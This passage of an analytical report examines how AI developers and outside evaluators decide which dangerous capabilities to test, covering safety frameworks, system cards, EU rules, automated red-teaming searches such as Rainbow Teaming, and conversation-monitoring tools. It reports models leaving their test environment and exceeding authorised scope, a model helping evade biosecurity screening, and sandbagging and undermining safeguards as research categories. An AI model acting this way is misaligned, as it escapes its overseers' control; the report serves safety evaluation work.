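The table shows the areas that can trigger extra safeguards at three companies. Anthropic's come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI's are the categories in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November. Google DeepMind's come from the third version of its framework, which it published in September 2025 and has since updated.

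| Company | Tracked areas | How a new area can join |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Making known chemical or biological weapons; developing new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose it, and the board approves it |
| OpenAI | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The company studies candidates and tracks those that meet its criteria |
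| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment | Staff identify risks as part of the company's risk management process |

An area's absence from a company's list is poor evidence that nobody thought of it. Google DeepMind tracks manipulation, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other company policies. Anthropic has no threshold for cyber-attacks, although its staff clearly know about them.

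OpenAI also named five "research categories" in that announcement: long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes such categories as possible sources of severe harm that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. To meet them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Testers can't measure a use that nobody has thought of, so such a use could never qualify.

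Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it is easier to assess.

These procedures give more detail on handling a candidate than on finding one. Anthropic's policy specifies who approves a new area but not how staff should look for one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes risk identification the first step, which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as systematic. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels", which prompt it to assess a risk before the ability becomes critical. These levels should give earlier warning of identified risks, but they don't help anyone think of new ones.

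Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it has to explain how it chooses which threats to assess. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, one of the eight claims in the argument about misaligned models is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which the company discusses for about two pages. That discussion is close to what Barnett and Thiergart wanted regulators to require, but it covers only one of the company's threat models.

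### What the system cards describe

According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, OpenAI's framework contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. System cards are more informative and show that companies also test for things outside their frameworks.

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The company explained in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its scaling policy had not required this decision. The policy had no threshold for hacking, but evaluators tested the model's hacking anyway.

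Of the card's 245 pages, 38 cover weapons, autonomy and cyber capabilities. Another 20 contain staff members' impressions, including striking or amusing outputs they came across over several weeks. Those 20 pages, along with reports from staff who used the model in their ordinary work, are probably the closest to open-ended testing. But companies choose what to report, so page counts don't show how testers spent their time.

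The card gives only scattered figures on how much effort went into testing. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Two chemical weapons experts probed its knowledge of their field. According to *Overview*, a summary of the card, a psychiatrist also spent about 20 hours talking to the model, but to assess its personality rather than to look for dangerous abilities. Anthropic admitted that late in the evaluation it found oversights that could have made it underestimate the model, and that it might have missed others.

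Later exercises were larger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from two research tasks that Anthropic set for people working with Claude Mythos 5.2, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Each task had 16 participants, who had up to 16 hours each. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with an estimated 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Participants had some freedom to develop their own ideas, but only within a scenario that Anthropic had chosen.

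OpenAI has tried to test for dangers it can't specify. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes EUREKA-Bench, which measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. A program checks each method's accuracy, and graders separately judge its novelty. OpenAI reasons that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to anticipate.

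Testing a general ability such as creativity is a sensible way to get some information about uses nobody has thought of. If many of those uses depend on creativity, evaluators can measure it without naming any of them. However, evaluators couldn't tell from a high score what the danger was, and they would learn little from a low score about uses that need no creativity, such as recognising an author's style.

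### Outside testers and the EU's rules

Outside testers often start from similar lists. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government bodies, to test for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. AISI looks at more than capabilities. It tested GPT-6 Astra's alignment and how well people could monitor the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

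METR, a research group that evaluates advanced models, has written more explicitly about exploration. Its *Safety Security Framework* has a chapter on exploratory evaluation and open-ended red-teaming, including how to use the findings. A later version, *Safety Security Framework Diff* (2025), marks which parts come from European rules and includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and properties.

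Those rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they can also show compliance in other ways and that the Commission could begin enforcing the underlying duties in August 2026. The safety chapter's drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet those duties, according to a statement on the same site.

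The Code names the same four risks that Anthropic's outside testers examined. Companies that sign it must also look for other risks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists inventories, scenario analysis and consultation with experts as example methods. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation that matches what potential misusers could manage. Signatories also need independent evaluators, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

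The Code also requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, to find unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's capabilities, and emergent properties. But the stated purpose is to understand a systemic risk better, so a company could apparently comply by exploring freely within cyber offence or another risk it has already identified. The Code also doesn't specify what share of testing must be open-ended. The requirement gives evaluators a reason to go beyond scripted tests, but the Code relies on the separate search for risks to identify a kind of harm that nobody has named.

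### Why evaluators use fixed lists

Fixed tests let evaluators notice when something has changed. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI its first findings four days later. In one of its standard tests, SecureBio asks the model for help with evading biosecurity screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested the same way. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request.

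SecureBio found a weakness in the model's safeguards rather than an overlooked ability, but the same reasoning applies to capabilities. If its staff had spent those four days exploring, they might have discovered something new, but they would have been less likely to notice that refusals had disappeared.

Companies can't give every possible misuse the same attention, so lists also help them focus on the gravest harms. Anthropic's legal compliance framework defines catastrophic risk as including more than 50 deaths in one incident or a billion dollars in damage. Under that definition, a team should test whether a model can help with a biological weapon before testing whether it can name an anonymous restaurant reviewer. The reviewer could still come to harm, and many small harms might add up to a large one.

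Listing a category in advance has already led to early warning of a serious risk. On 7 August 2026, almost four weeks before publishing the system card for its upcoming Astra model, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical cyber abilities in the model. OpenAI had the tests and a threshold ready because cybersecurity was already on the list.

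### Yesterday's worries

In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment, which the test's designers had not planned for. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a later model, describes a new test that the company developed only in response to the incident. It checks whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is hard or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The new test may prevent a repeat.

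Anthropic has acknowledged the general problem. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring its staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. One of its reasons was that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks". Its list has also changed repeatedly, with nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 developers with a procedure for updating their policies.

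Different organisations' lists are also less independent than they look. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU. If regulators start from the companies' lists, and companies then test for what regulators name, agreement between the lists is weak evidence that they are complete. The experiments on designers suggest that seeing an existing list could also narrow people's ideas, although regulators may have just agreed with the companies' priorities.

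But replacing fixed tests with judgement makes it easier for a company to decide that a worrying result doesn't quite count, because no score was set beforehand. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* criticises some of Anthropic's evaluations for drifting from formal tests towards "vibe checks", largely because models had begun to pass the formal tests. Mowshowitz wants the company to explain what result would have triggered its next biology threshold. He thinks its decisions are usually good but doubts that relying on judgement would catch a sudden jump in ability.

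Fixed lists seem right for most pre-release testing, because the listed harms are grave and evaluators know how to test for at least some of them. Dropping a biological weapons test to make time for exploration would be a mistake. Evaluators should still reserve some time for uses outside the list. They could write down their own ideas before reading it, which would take little time and might reduce any narrowing of their ideas by the list. Programs can also do some of this exploration. The right amount of time depends on how soon further testing of the listed areas stops finding anything, and companies don't seem to publish that.

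### Deadlines, costs and secrecy

Evaluators may run a narrow set of tests because they lack the time to try their other ideas. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, and only seven of those days with the updated launch candidates. OpenAI released the model four days later.

Deadlines have also affected Anthropic's evaluators. The company's early policy called for comprehensive tests every three months, but this left too little time to test thoroughly and improve methods, so the company changed the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) reports that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked chain-of-thought prompting, more than two years after Google researchers published the technique. Anthropic's staff must have known about it, so a lack of imagination can't explain the omission.

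Cost matters most for tests that need people. A company can rerun an automated benchmark cheaply, but it has to recruit and pay experts for a two-day exercise. Exploration is also harder to justify in a budget, because a week of it may produce nothing to report.

Security rules limit who can test models. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports that the EU's Code requires independent evaluators to have relevant academic or professional expertise and follow strict confidentiality protocols. These requirements are reasonable for people who will handle a model without its safeguards, but they would probably exclude most of the adventure-game players who discovered step-by-step prompting in GPT-3. Companies also withhold details that could help attackers, so outsiders often can't tell whether a test was never run or was kept secret.

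Incentives may narrow testing too. A company gets credit for testing the risks that regulators name, while finding a new one creates extra work and perhaps a delay. The EU's requirement for open-ended testing encourages a broader search, but a company can satisfy it without exploring very far. The wording of instructions can affect what red-teamers find, so even volunteers may test only for the risks their instructions name.

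Readers can't distinguish these pressures from fixation using published documents, which record the tests a team ran but not the ideas it had. Companies could help by keeping dated lists of the threats they considered but didn't test, with reasons, and showing them to AISI or another trusted reviewer. Specialists from other fields could then suggest harmful uses without seeing the lists. If most of their suggestions were already on a company's list, its main problem would be time or priorities. If the company had neither tested nor listed many of the serious suggestions, it would have evidence that its evaluators were failing to think of them.

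## Automated search for untried uses

A language model can propose tests much faster than a panel of specialists, for a few cents each. If it proposes some tests that people wouldn't have thought of, evaluators could use it to fill gaps in their own ideas. Researchers have built several systems that search this way. Most look for prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and a few look for abilities.

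### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one language model, the "scientist", invent tests for another, the "subject". In their main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o filled both roles. The scientist writes "task families", which are short programs containing two versions of a task, the instructions and a way to score the answers. The system repeats these steps:

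1. It keeps an archive of task families. The researchers start it off with trivial ones, such as repeating the words "Hello, world!"
2. The scientist receives an archived family that the subject managed, with summaries of some others, and writes a new one. Its instructions ask for tasks that could reveal surprising abilities or failures. It has up to five rounds to revise the draft, and it can make the task harder or easier after seeing how the subject did.
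3. A novelty filter converts the new family's description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the five closest families in the archive. GPT-4o compares them and decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". If it isn't, the system discards it.
4. The subject attempts the tasks five times, reasoning step by step.
5. A program scores answers that are simply right or wrong, and GPT-4o judges the rest. The system then stores the family as an ability if the subject usually succeeded, or as a failure if it didn't.

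After 5,000 rounds, the archive contained 1,330 new families in 25 clusters, including legal drafting, recipes and musical composition. The run cost $450, or about 10 cents per proposal and 34 cents per family kept. About 20% of proposals were still passing the novelty filter at the end, so the search had not run out of new families.

Lu and colleagues paid people online to check the tasks, and these people judged 92.2% of them clear and valid. They also marked GPT-4o's answers. The automatic scores agreed with theirs at an F1 of 0.86, where

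F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of automatically passed answers that people also passed, and recall is the share of answers passed by people that the automatic scoring also passed. Agreement was lower on tasks that people rated very difficult. The scores people gave GPT-4o were much lower on harder tasks, but its automatic pass rate hardly changed. The automatic scoring therefore probably passed a fair number of wrong answers to hard questions. This is a serious weakness in a search for unexpected abilities, since many of those would involve hard tasks.

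The choice of scientist made a large difference to what the search produced.

| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 1,395 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated more unusual tasks, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. But 9 of its 46 clusters have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. Some of the apparent variety may come from applying the same theme to many subjects.

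Lu and colleagues also ran GPT-4o from three random starting points, for 500 rounds each, and got roughly the same spread of tasks every time. They interpret this stability as reflecting the subject's abilities. It could just as well reflect the scientist, in which case repeating the search would mostly miss the same things. They recommend using several scientists, which should help if the models have different gaps.

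### Did it find anything that experts didn't know?

Most of the published highlights are familiar kinds of puzzle, such as filling a three-by-three grid so that every line adds up to 15, and none is clearly an ability that experts had missed.

Lu and colleagues single out a logic puzzle that GPT-4o solved. They describe it as a new variant of "Einstein's riddle" with 17 clues and say they couldn't find it online. The version in their appendix has 15 clues, which match those of the zebra puzzle almost word for word. The zebra puzzle has circulated since the 1960s, so GPT-4o could easily have learned the answer from its training data.

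Another highlighted success is on a spatial reasoning task that describes an object from the front, from the side and from above, and asks what it is. As written, the object is seven units tall in the front view and five in the side view, so no object fits the description. GPT-4o answered that it was a pyramid measuring three units from base to apex and five units overall, and the system recorded a success.

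One of the listed failures is doubtful too. GPT-4o had to capitalise every word of a sentence and then replace "dog" with "cat". After the first step, the sentence contained "Dog" but no "dog", so leaving "Dog" unchanged was arguably correct.

The researchers chose these examples by hand after two quicker methods had failed. They asked people online to mark the tasks they found surprising, but people marked about 37% of them. They also asked the model to predict which ones people would find surprising, but its predictions were unreliable. So the search can produce thousands of candidates with little effort, but someone who knows the field still has to pick out the discoveries.

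The full public archive could contain a real discovery. It would be hard to prove, because nobody recorded beforehand what experts expected GPT-4o to be able to do.

The experiment's safety rules also prevented some kinds of discovery. The researchers told the scientist not to download data or open files, so it had to write all the material for each task itself. It couldn't fairly test whether a model can identify the author of a text, for example, because that requires unpublished writing by real people.

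A later system concentrates on one subject at a time. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 abilities, and write more than 8,500 problems to test them. Testing every ability in a large field would be expensive, so their method predicts a model's score on untested abilities from its scores on similar ones. It can then choose to test whichever ability has the most uncertain prediction:

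next test = the ability whose predicted score has the largest variance

This saves money if similar abilities have similar scores. An unexpected ability may score differently from similar ones, and the method could predict a low score for it without ever testing it. The method also can't choose an ability that o4-mini left off the list.

### Searching inside a grid

Systems that search for ways past a model's safeguards usually start from harms that people have already listed. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each of the 100 cells stores the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

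At each step, the program picks a stored prompt and a different cell, and a language model rewrites the prompt to fit that cell. A role-play prompt about planning a crime might become a misspelled prompt about a scam. Another model then compares the target's answers to the new prompt and to the cell's current prompt, and the program keeps whichever prompt drew the more unsafe answer. After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the stored prompts worked against two of Meta's Llama models, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

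The program chooses the cell before the model rewrites the prompt, partly because the model might otherwise neglect whole categories. This is a good way to keep a search from narrowing, and a human team could do the same by assigning testers to cells at random. But the program can't add an eleventh risk to the grid, and Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed categories are a limitation.

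Several newer systems improve other parts of the method:

- *RainbowPlus* (2025) stores many prompts per cell. Against one model, it produced 10,418 different prompts, compared with 100 for the original method.
- *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains models to generate attacks, instead of only altering individual prompts.
- *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) varies labelled strategies, which makes the results easier for people to read but leaves a smaller space to search.
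- *CART* (2026) crosses categories of risk with nine categories of model ability, so evaluators can see which combinations nobody has tested.

A hundred times as many prompts may not include a single new kind of harm. *CART* is probably the most useful of these for capability evaluators, because an empty cell in its grid could point to an overlooked way of causing a known harm. But people chose the rows and columns, and many of its starting cases come from published collections of past attacks and known security risks.

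A search without a grid doesn't necessarily range more widely. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested a search in which a program grouped similar prompts into "species" as it went along. Every run began with the same 50 prompts from existing collections of harmful questions and tried 2,000 prompts in all. The most successful prompts became less varied in every version of the method. In one version, they were mostly variants of a few starting topics, and keeping more species didn't reliably make them more varied.

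This probably happens because the program selects prompts that succeed, so it keeps returning to what worked before. Kim and colleagues' human testers similarly kept reusing role-play. A grid prevents this by making the program search every listed category, but the program then can't search outside those categories. Nobody seems to have built a search that avoids both problems.

Anthropic has two tools for testing what models tend to do, rather than what they can do. Bloom generates many scenarios to test for one named behaviour, such as self-preservation. Petri explores a model's behaviour more broadly, but from scenarios that its users specify. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 ready-made scenarios. Feffer and colleagues point out that even when red-teaming is automated, a person still decides how to frame the exercise.

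### Recognising something new

An automated search system has to recognise any new kind of harm it draws out. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) tested whether language models could spot ten categories of manipulation in other models' answers. They did best when given only the definition of the category to look for, worse when given all ten definitions, and worst when given none. Even with all ten definitions, OpenAI's o3 missed a third of the manipulations and GPT-5.4 missed nearly a fifth.

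A search for uses no one has thought of is most like the version with no definitions, so it may help to keep the answers that the judge passes as harmless and have people read a random sample of them. These readers would probably find few new harms, but evaluators would not depend entirely on the judge.

### Are language models fixated too?

If models get stuck on familiar uses the way people do, a scientist model may overlook the same uses as the evaluators it is meant to help. Researchers have mainly used household objects to test whether models get stuck this way.

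*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) presents 1,683 everyday problems, most of which call for using an object in an unusual way, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. On a sample of 323, most models were right 35% to 42% of the time, compared with 65.1% for an arbitrary person. But some problems had no solution, and people were much better at recognizing these. When people and GPT-4 each made several attempts, GPT-4 was slightly better at finding a solution where one existed. Tian and colleagues suggest that functional fixedness may have held people back. One common mistake the models made was to propose physically impossible plans, such as picking up an egg yolk with chopsticks. This looks more like a poor understanding of objects than functional fixedness.

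Newer models soon caught up with people on a simpler test. In *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025), people and models had to choose a substitute for a missing tool, such as a table tennis racket for digging a hole. The wrong answers included objects that people associate with the task, such as a chef's hat when you need to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven gloves. GPT-4o scored 85% when it assessed each object in turn, about the same as 100 British participants. It scored about 11 to 13 percentage points lower when it had to answer immediately. Both people and models were less accurate when they had more objects to choose from.

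Choosing from a list is easier than working out how to use an object. *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on tasks from a set of 14,000. Each task required the model to name an object, the useful part of it and the property that makes it work. Models often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and property. Larger models were only a little better, and Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, beat OpenAI's GPT-5 models at finding new uses for tools.

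Qian and colleagues also tried a technique close to McCaffrey's generic-parts technique. They told GPT-4.1-mini to split each object into parts, list the physical properties of each part and work out what it could do. On 100 of the *MacGyver* problems, the average feasibility score rose from 3.44 to 3.52 out of 5, but the answers scored lower on creativity. Perhaps a model gains little from the technique because it can already list an object's parts and has more trouble identifying which one matters. However, GPT-4.1-mini is a small model, and another model judged its answers.

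Language models also show something like the Einstellung effect. *MedEinst* (2026) tested them on medical cases in which subtle evidence contradicts the diagnosis that first seems likely. Larger models were no better at resisting the obvious diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at ordinary cases but had a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%, higher than that of some weaker models. This resembles the chess masters' failure to see past the smothered mate, although a model may favour a diagnosis simply because it is common in its training data.

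*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to asking a model for untried uses. It compared 25 ways of asking five models for ideas, using 81 briefs that ranged from designing an irrigation system to writing messages for a political campaign. On well-known creativity tasks, the models produced more ideas, but these were less novel and less varied. Short prompts that asked for wild ideas, or for ideas outside the usual categories, increased novelty the most. Prompts based on elaborate creativity methods generally did no better than the short ones.

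An evaluator could easily adapt one of their approaches by asking a model for harmful uses, having it sort them into categories, and then asking for uses that fit none of those categories. This resembles the steering feedback that helped students in the egg experiment. But Carichon and colleagues measured novelty by how far an idea's meaning was from ordinary answers, so an absurd idea could score well, and evaluators would still have to discard many nonsensical ideas.

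The five models' ideas remained similar whatever the prompt, and most involved digital technology. This weakens the case for using several scientist models, since models from different companies could all miss the same use. The case still has some support, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed many tasks that GPT-4o had not.

All these tests except *MedEinst* used objects or design problems, and almost all of them gave the model the goal. The models tested are also older than today's best. The studies are fairly good evidence that language models favour familiar ideas, but evaluators can't use them to estimate how many harmful uses a current model would fail to suggest.

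### When people get their ideas from a model

Evaluators could also ask a model for ideas and do the testing themselves. But the model's suggestions might narrow their thinking, as Jansson and Smith's drawings narrowed engineering students' ideas.

*The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024) tested this with designers. They all saw an example design with 14 notable features, then sketched their own ideas with no help, with Google's image search or with an AI image generator. The researchers counted how many of the 14 features appeared in each sketch. Designers who used the image generator fixated more on the example and produced fewer and less varied ideas than those with no help.

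One possible reason is that a designer has to describe a picture before the generator can make it. A designer already thinking of the example will probably describe something similar and get a polished picture of it. Likewise, an evaluator who types "ways a chatbot could help a hacker" may get a long, convincing list of ways to hack.

Other results conflict with this one. *Inkspire* (2025) reviews experiments on AI and design fixation and finds them contradictory, though many suggest that AI helps people produce more ideas. The paper's own tool shows designers rough sketches instead of finished images, on the theory that finished ones are more likely to fix their minds on one design.

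Carichon and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which AI made individuals' work more creative but made different people's work more alike. If ten evaluators consult the same model, each might write a better list of uses to test, but the ten lists together might cover fewer uses than if no one had consulted it. A team could guard against this by having only some of its members use the model.

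### Watching what people actually do

Developers can also look for new uses in their records of user conversations. Every day, millions of users type in goals that no evaluator would think of. No company could have staff read all these conversations, and users wouldn't want it to.

*Clio* (2024) describes a system Anthropic built to summarise user conversations automatically. A language model first notes the main features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details. The system converts these notes into lists of numbers and groups similar conversations into clusters. A model then writes a summary of each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Staff can start from a broad category such as writing assistance and work down to a narrow one such as help with a dark comedy.

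With this approach, nobody at the company has to think of a use in advance. Users provide the goal, which most of the experiments and search systems lack. Once staff notice a worrying use, they can write a test for it and run it on older and newer models.

Clio's main disadvantage is that it can find a use only after people have started using the model that way. Staff might still have time to respond to a slow fraud, but if someone needs only one successful conversation to plan an attack, finding it in next month's summary is too late.

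Rare uses are also the hardest to see. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's summaries, explains that Clio removes clusters with few users or few conversations, for example fewer than 50. In a sample of a million conversations, a use would have to account for at least one in 20,000 to pass that threshold. A new harmful use probably starts with only a few people. Lowering the threshold would reveal rarer uses but make it easier to identify the users.

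Even a common use can be hard to spot if it looks like something ordinary. Clio's clustering method assigns every conversation to the nearest cluster, so a request to work out who wrote an anonymous complaint might end up among requests for help with editing. AI Dungeon players found a step-by-step prompting trick for GPT-3, which a system that sorts conversations by topic would probably have filed under adventure stories.

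Clio also covers only conversations on Anthropic's own services. When people run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer has no conversations to search. Those users can remove the model's safeguards, so some of the most harmful new uses may appear where no developer can see them.

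## Can the uses of a model be listed in advance?

Evaluators can draw on people, programs and conversation records to add to a list of a model's uses, but they can't tell from any of these when the list is complete. Some theorists think nobody could complete such a list even for a screwdriver. Others have studied why makers know so little about what people will do with their products, or how to estimate what a list leaves out. Most of this work has nothing to do with AI, so evaluators have to apply it with some care.

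### The uses of a screwdriver

The biologist Stuart Kauffman often asks people to name all the uses of a screwdriver. You can drive a screw with it, open a can of paint or wedge a door. You can also tie it to a stick, spear fish with it, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013) argues that nobody could finish the list, because the number of uses is indefinite and the uses have no natural order, unlike whole numbers, where you always know which comes next. Kauffman concludes that no procedure can list all the uses, or even search for a new one.

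*The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021) makes the same argument about an engine block. It can drive a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or serve as a paperweight. But you can't deduce from its use as a paperweight that its corners would crack coconuts. Uses also depend on what else exists. In 1265, nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection.

The uses of an AI model also depend on its surroundings, which can change after the evaluation. For example, a model can be used to work out from electricity readings when a home is empty only if the meter takes readings often enough, and the answer matters only to someone who wants the home empty.

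Kauffman's two premises don't quite lead to his conclusion, because a program can list things that have no natural order. The phrase "short an electric connection" has 28 characters. A program that printed every 28-character string of letters and spaces would eventually print it, along with about 10⁴⁰ others (27²⁸). Given enough time, someone in 1265 could have written the phrase down the same way, but wouldn't have recognised it as a use.

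Kauffman and Roli mention the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book, and point out that a book differs from a random string of letters only because of the meaning a reader gives it. Their argument therefore works better as a claim about recognising uses than about listing them. Lu and colleagues had much the same difficulty picking out the surprising tasks from their automated search.

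Kauffman and Roli go much further and conclude that set theory can't apply to uses that emerge over time, and that numbers can't either. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* (Garte, Marshall and Kauffman, 2025) extends the point to evolution in general. Evaluators don't need to settle this, because Kauffman and Roli accept that we can model what exists at a given moment.

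*Towards a logic of affordances* (2025) suggests how a model of that kind could handle uses. ("Affordance" is a psychologist's term for something an object lets you do.) It treats fetching as a relation between an animal, a toy and an environment. Once you specify all three, you can ask whether some dog could fetch some stick there, or whether every dog could fetch every stick. Similarly, an evaluator could ask whether some fraudster could profit from a given model and set of tools, or whether every fraudster could. But an evaluator can apply the logic only to uses that someone has already thought of, such as fetching or fraud.

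### Do evaluators need the whole list?

The best objection to Kauffman is that evaluators can ignore most uses. People can plan a wedding with a chatbot in countless ways, and nobody has to test for any of them. Dangerous uses may be far fewer, and all of them must leave somebody worse off. Since the harms are mostly old, evaluators can use a threat model to start from a short list of harms and work backwards to the uses that could cause them.

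Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, assume a much simpler structure. Their mathematical model of testing places every danger on a single scale of severity. Suppose an AI model has passed some threshold on that scale by a distance d, and the tests covering that stretch have a constant sensitivity r. The chance that evaluators notice is then

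1 − e^(−r × d)

When r is 2 and d is 1, evaluators notice 86% of the time. If nobody has written a test for that stretch, r is zero and they have no chance of noticing. But on a single scale, they could at least see where the gap was and write tests to fill it.

Real dangers don't fit so neatly on a single scale. Bova and colleagues defend the assumption that they do by noting that evaluators expect more severe capabilities to be harder for a model to achieve. That may be true within one area, such as hacking. It's much less clear where the scale should place identifying an anonymous critic, and a model could be excellent at that but poor at hacking. Testing for one ability would then leave a gap in what evaluators know about the other, and the scale wouldn't show it.

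Working backwards from harms also has limits. The harms may be few, but there are many ways to cause them, and these change with circumstances. For example, burglars couldn't use meter readings to guide them before modern meters existed. Evaluators also can't set aside the harmless uses first, because many uses, such as identifying authors, are harmless or dangerous depending on who wants the result.

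The objection is strongest for the most serious harms. The ways to kill thousands of people are probably limited, and specialists know many of the difficult steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and producing enough of it. Evaluators can test whether a model helps with those steps even if they haven't imagined every plot. For smaller harms, which need no rare materials or skills, Kauffman's argument seems closer to the truth.

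That is a reason to keep lists open to additions rather than abandon them. *A Holistic, Non-algorithmic View of Cultural Evolution* (2014) praises a computer model of how artefacts evolve, built by the psychologist Liane Gabora, because its users can add new attributes and perspectives as they go. The fixed grid in Rainbow Teaming doesn't allow this, but a human team could easily let its testers add categories.

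### Knowledge that stays with users

Even if the list could be completed, evaluators might be the wrong people to write it. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to transfer to the people who need it in a form they can use. Some information is sticky because the people who have it can't put it into words. For example, swimmers stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and most of them probably don't know they do this.

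Information can also be sticky because nobody knows which part of it matters. The designers of a new aeroplane can't tell beforehand which details of its use will cause trouble, so to avoid every fault they would have to learn an enormous amount about the conditions in which people will fly it. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards. Work on each fault moved between the factory and the designers' laboratory, two or three hours away by car, about twice on average. No single fact was very hard to bring to the laboratory, but the engineers couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had tried things at the factory.

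DeMonaco, Ali and von Hippel searched for new uses of 29 new prescription drugs that American regulators had approved in 1998. They found 143 reported over the next five years, or almost five per drug. They then traced the first report of each use, surveyed its authors, and found that practising clinicians had discovered 82 of the 143 uses (57%) without the involvement of drug companies or university researchers.

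This can happen without fixation. A doctor whose patient has run out of options has a strong reason to try a drug approved for another condition, and can see whether it works. A company chemist may think flexibly but never meet that patient. The same could be true of AI models, since some of the people who got GPT-3 to reason in steps were players who wanted a better story.

The count doesn't rule out fixation, though. The companies may also have thought of many of the 82 uses but dismissed them because they decided a trial wasn't worth the money. Doctors might find more uses just by making more attempts, since there are far more practising doctors than drug researchers. The count also includes only reported uses.

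Makers can't rely on users to tell them about new uses they discover. Von Hippel, DeMonaco and de Jong report in *Market failure in the diffusion of clinician-developed innovations* that clinicians who discover a new use typically put little effort into spreading it. Someone who finds a profitable way to commit fraud with a chatbot has even less reason to tell the developer.

If sticky information is the main problem, a company would do better to recruit people who already know the needs, such as fraud investigators, than to give its testers exercises for breaking fixation. A single interview probably wouldn't be enough, because the investigator doesn't know what the model can do and the evaluator doesn't know which details of a fraud matter. They might have to go back and forth, as von Hippel's engineers did.

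Language models could make some of this knowledge easier for evaluators to obtain. They have learned from a great deal of text that people wrote about their jobs, and an evaluator can ask them about it with little effort. They would still lack what people never write down.

### What a judge can't tell apart

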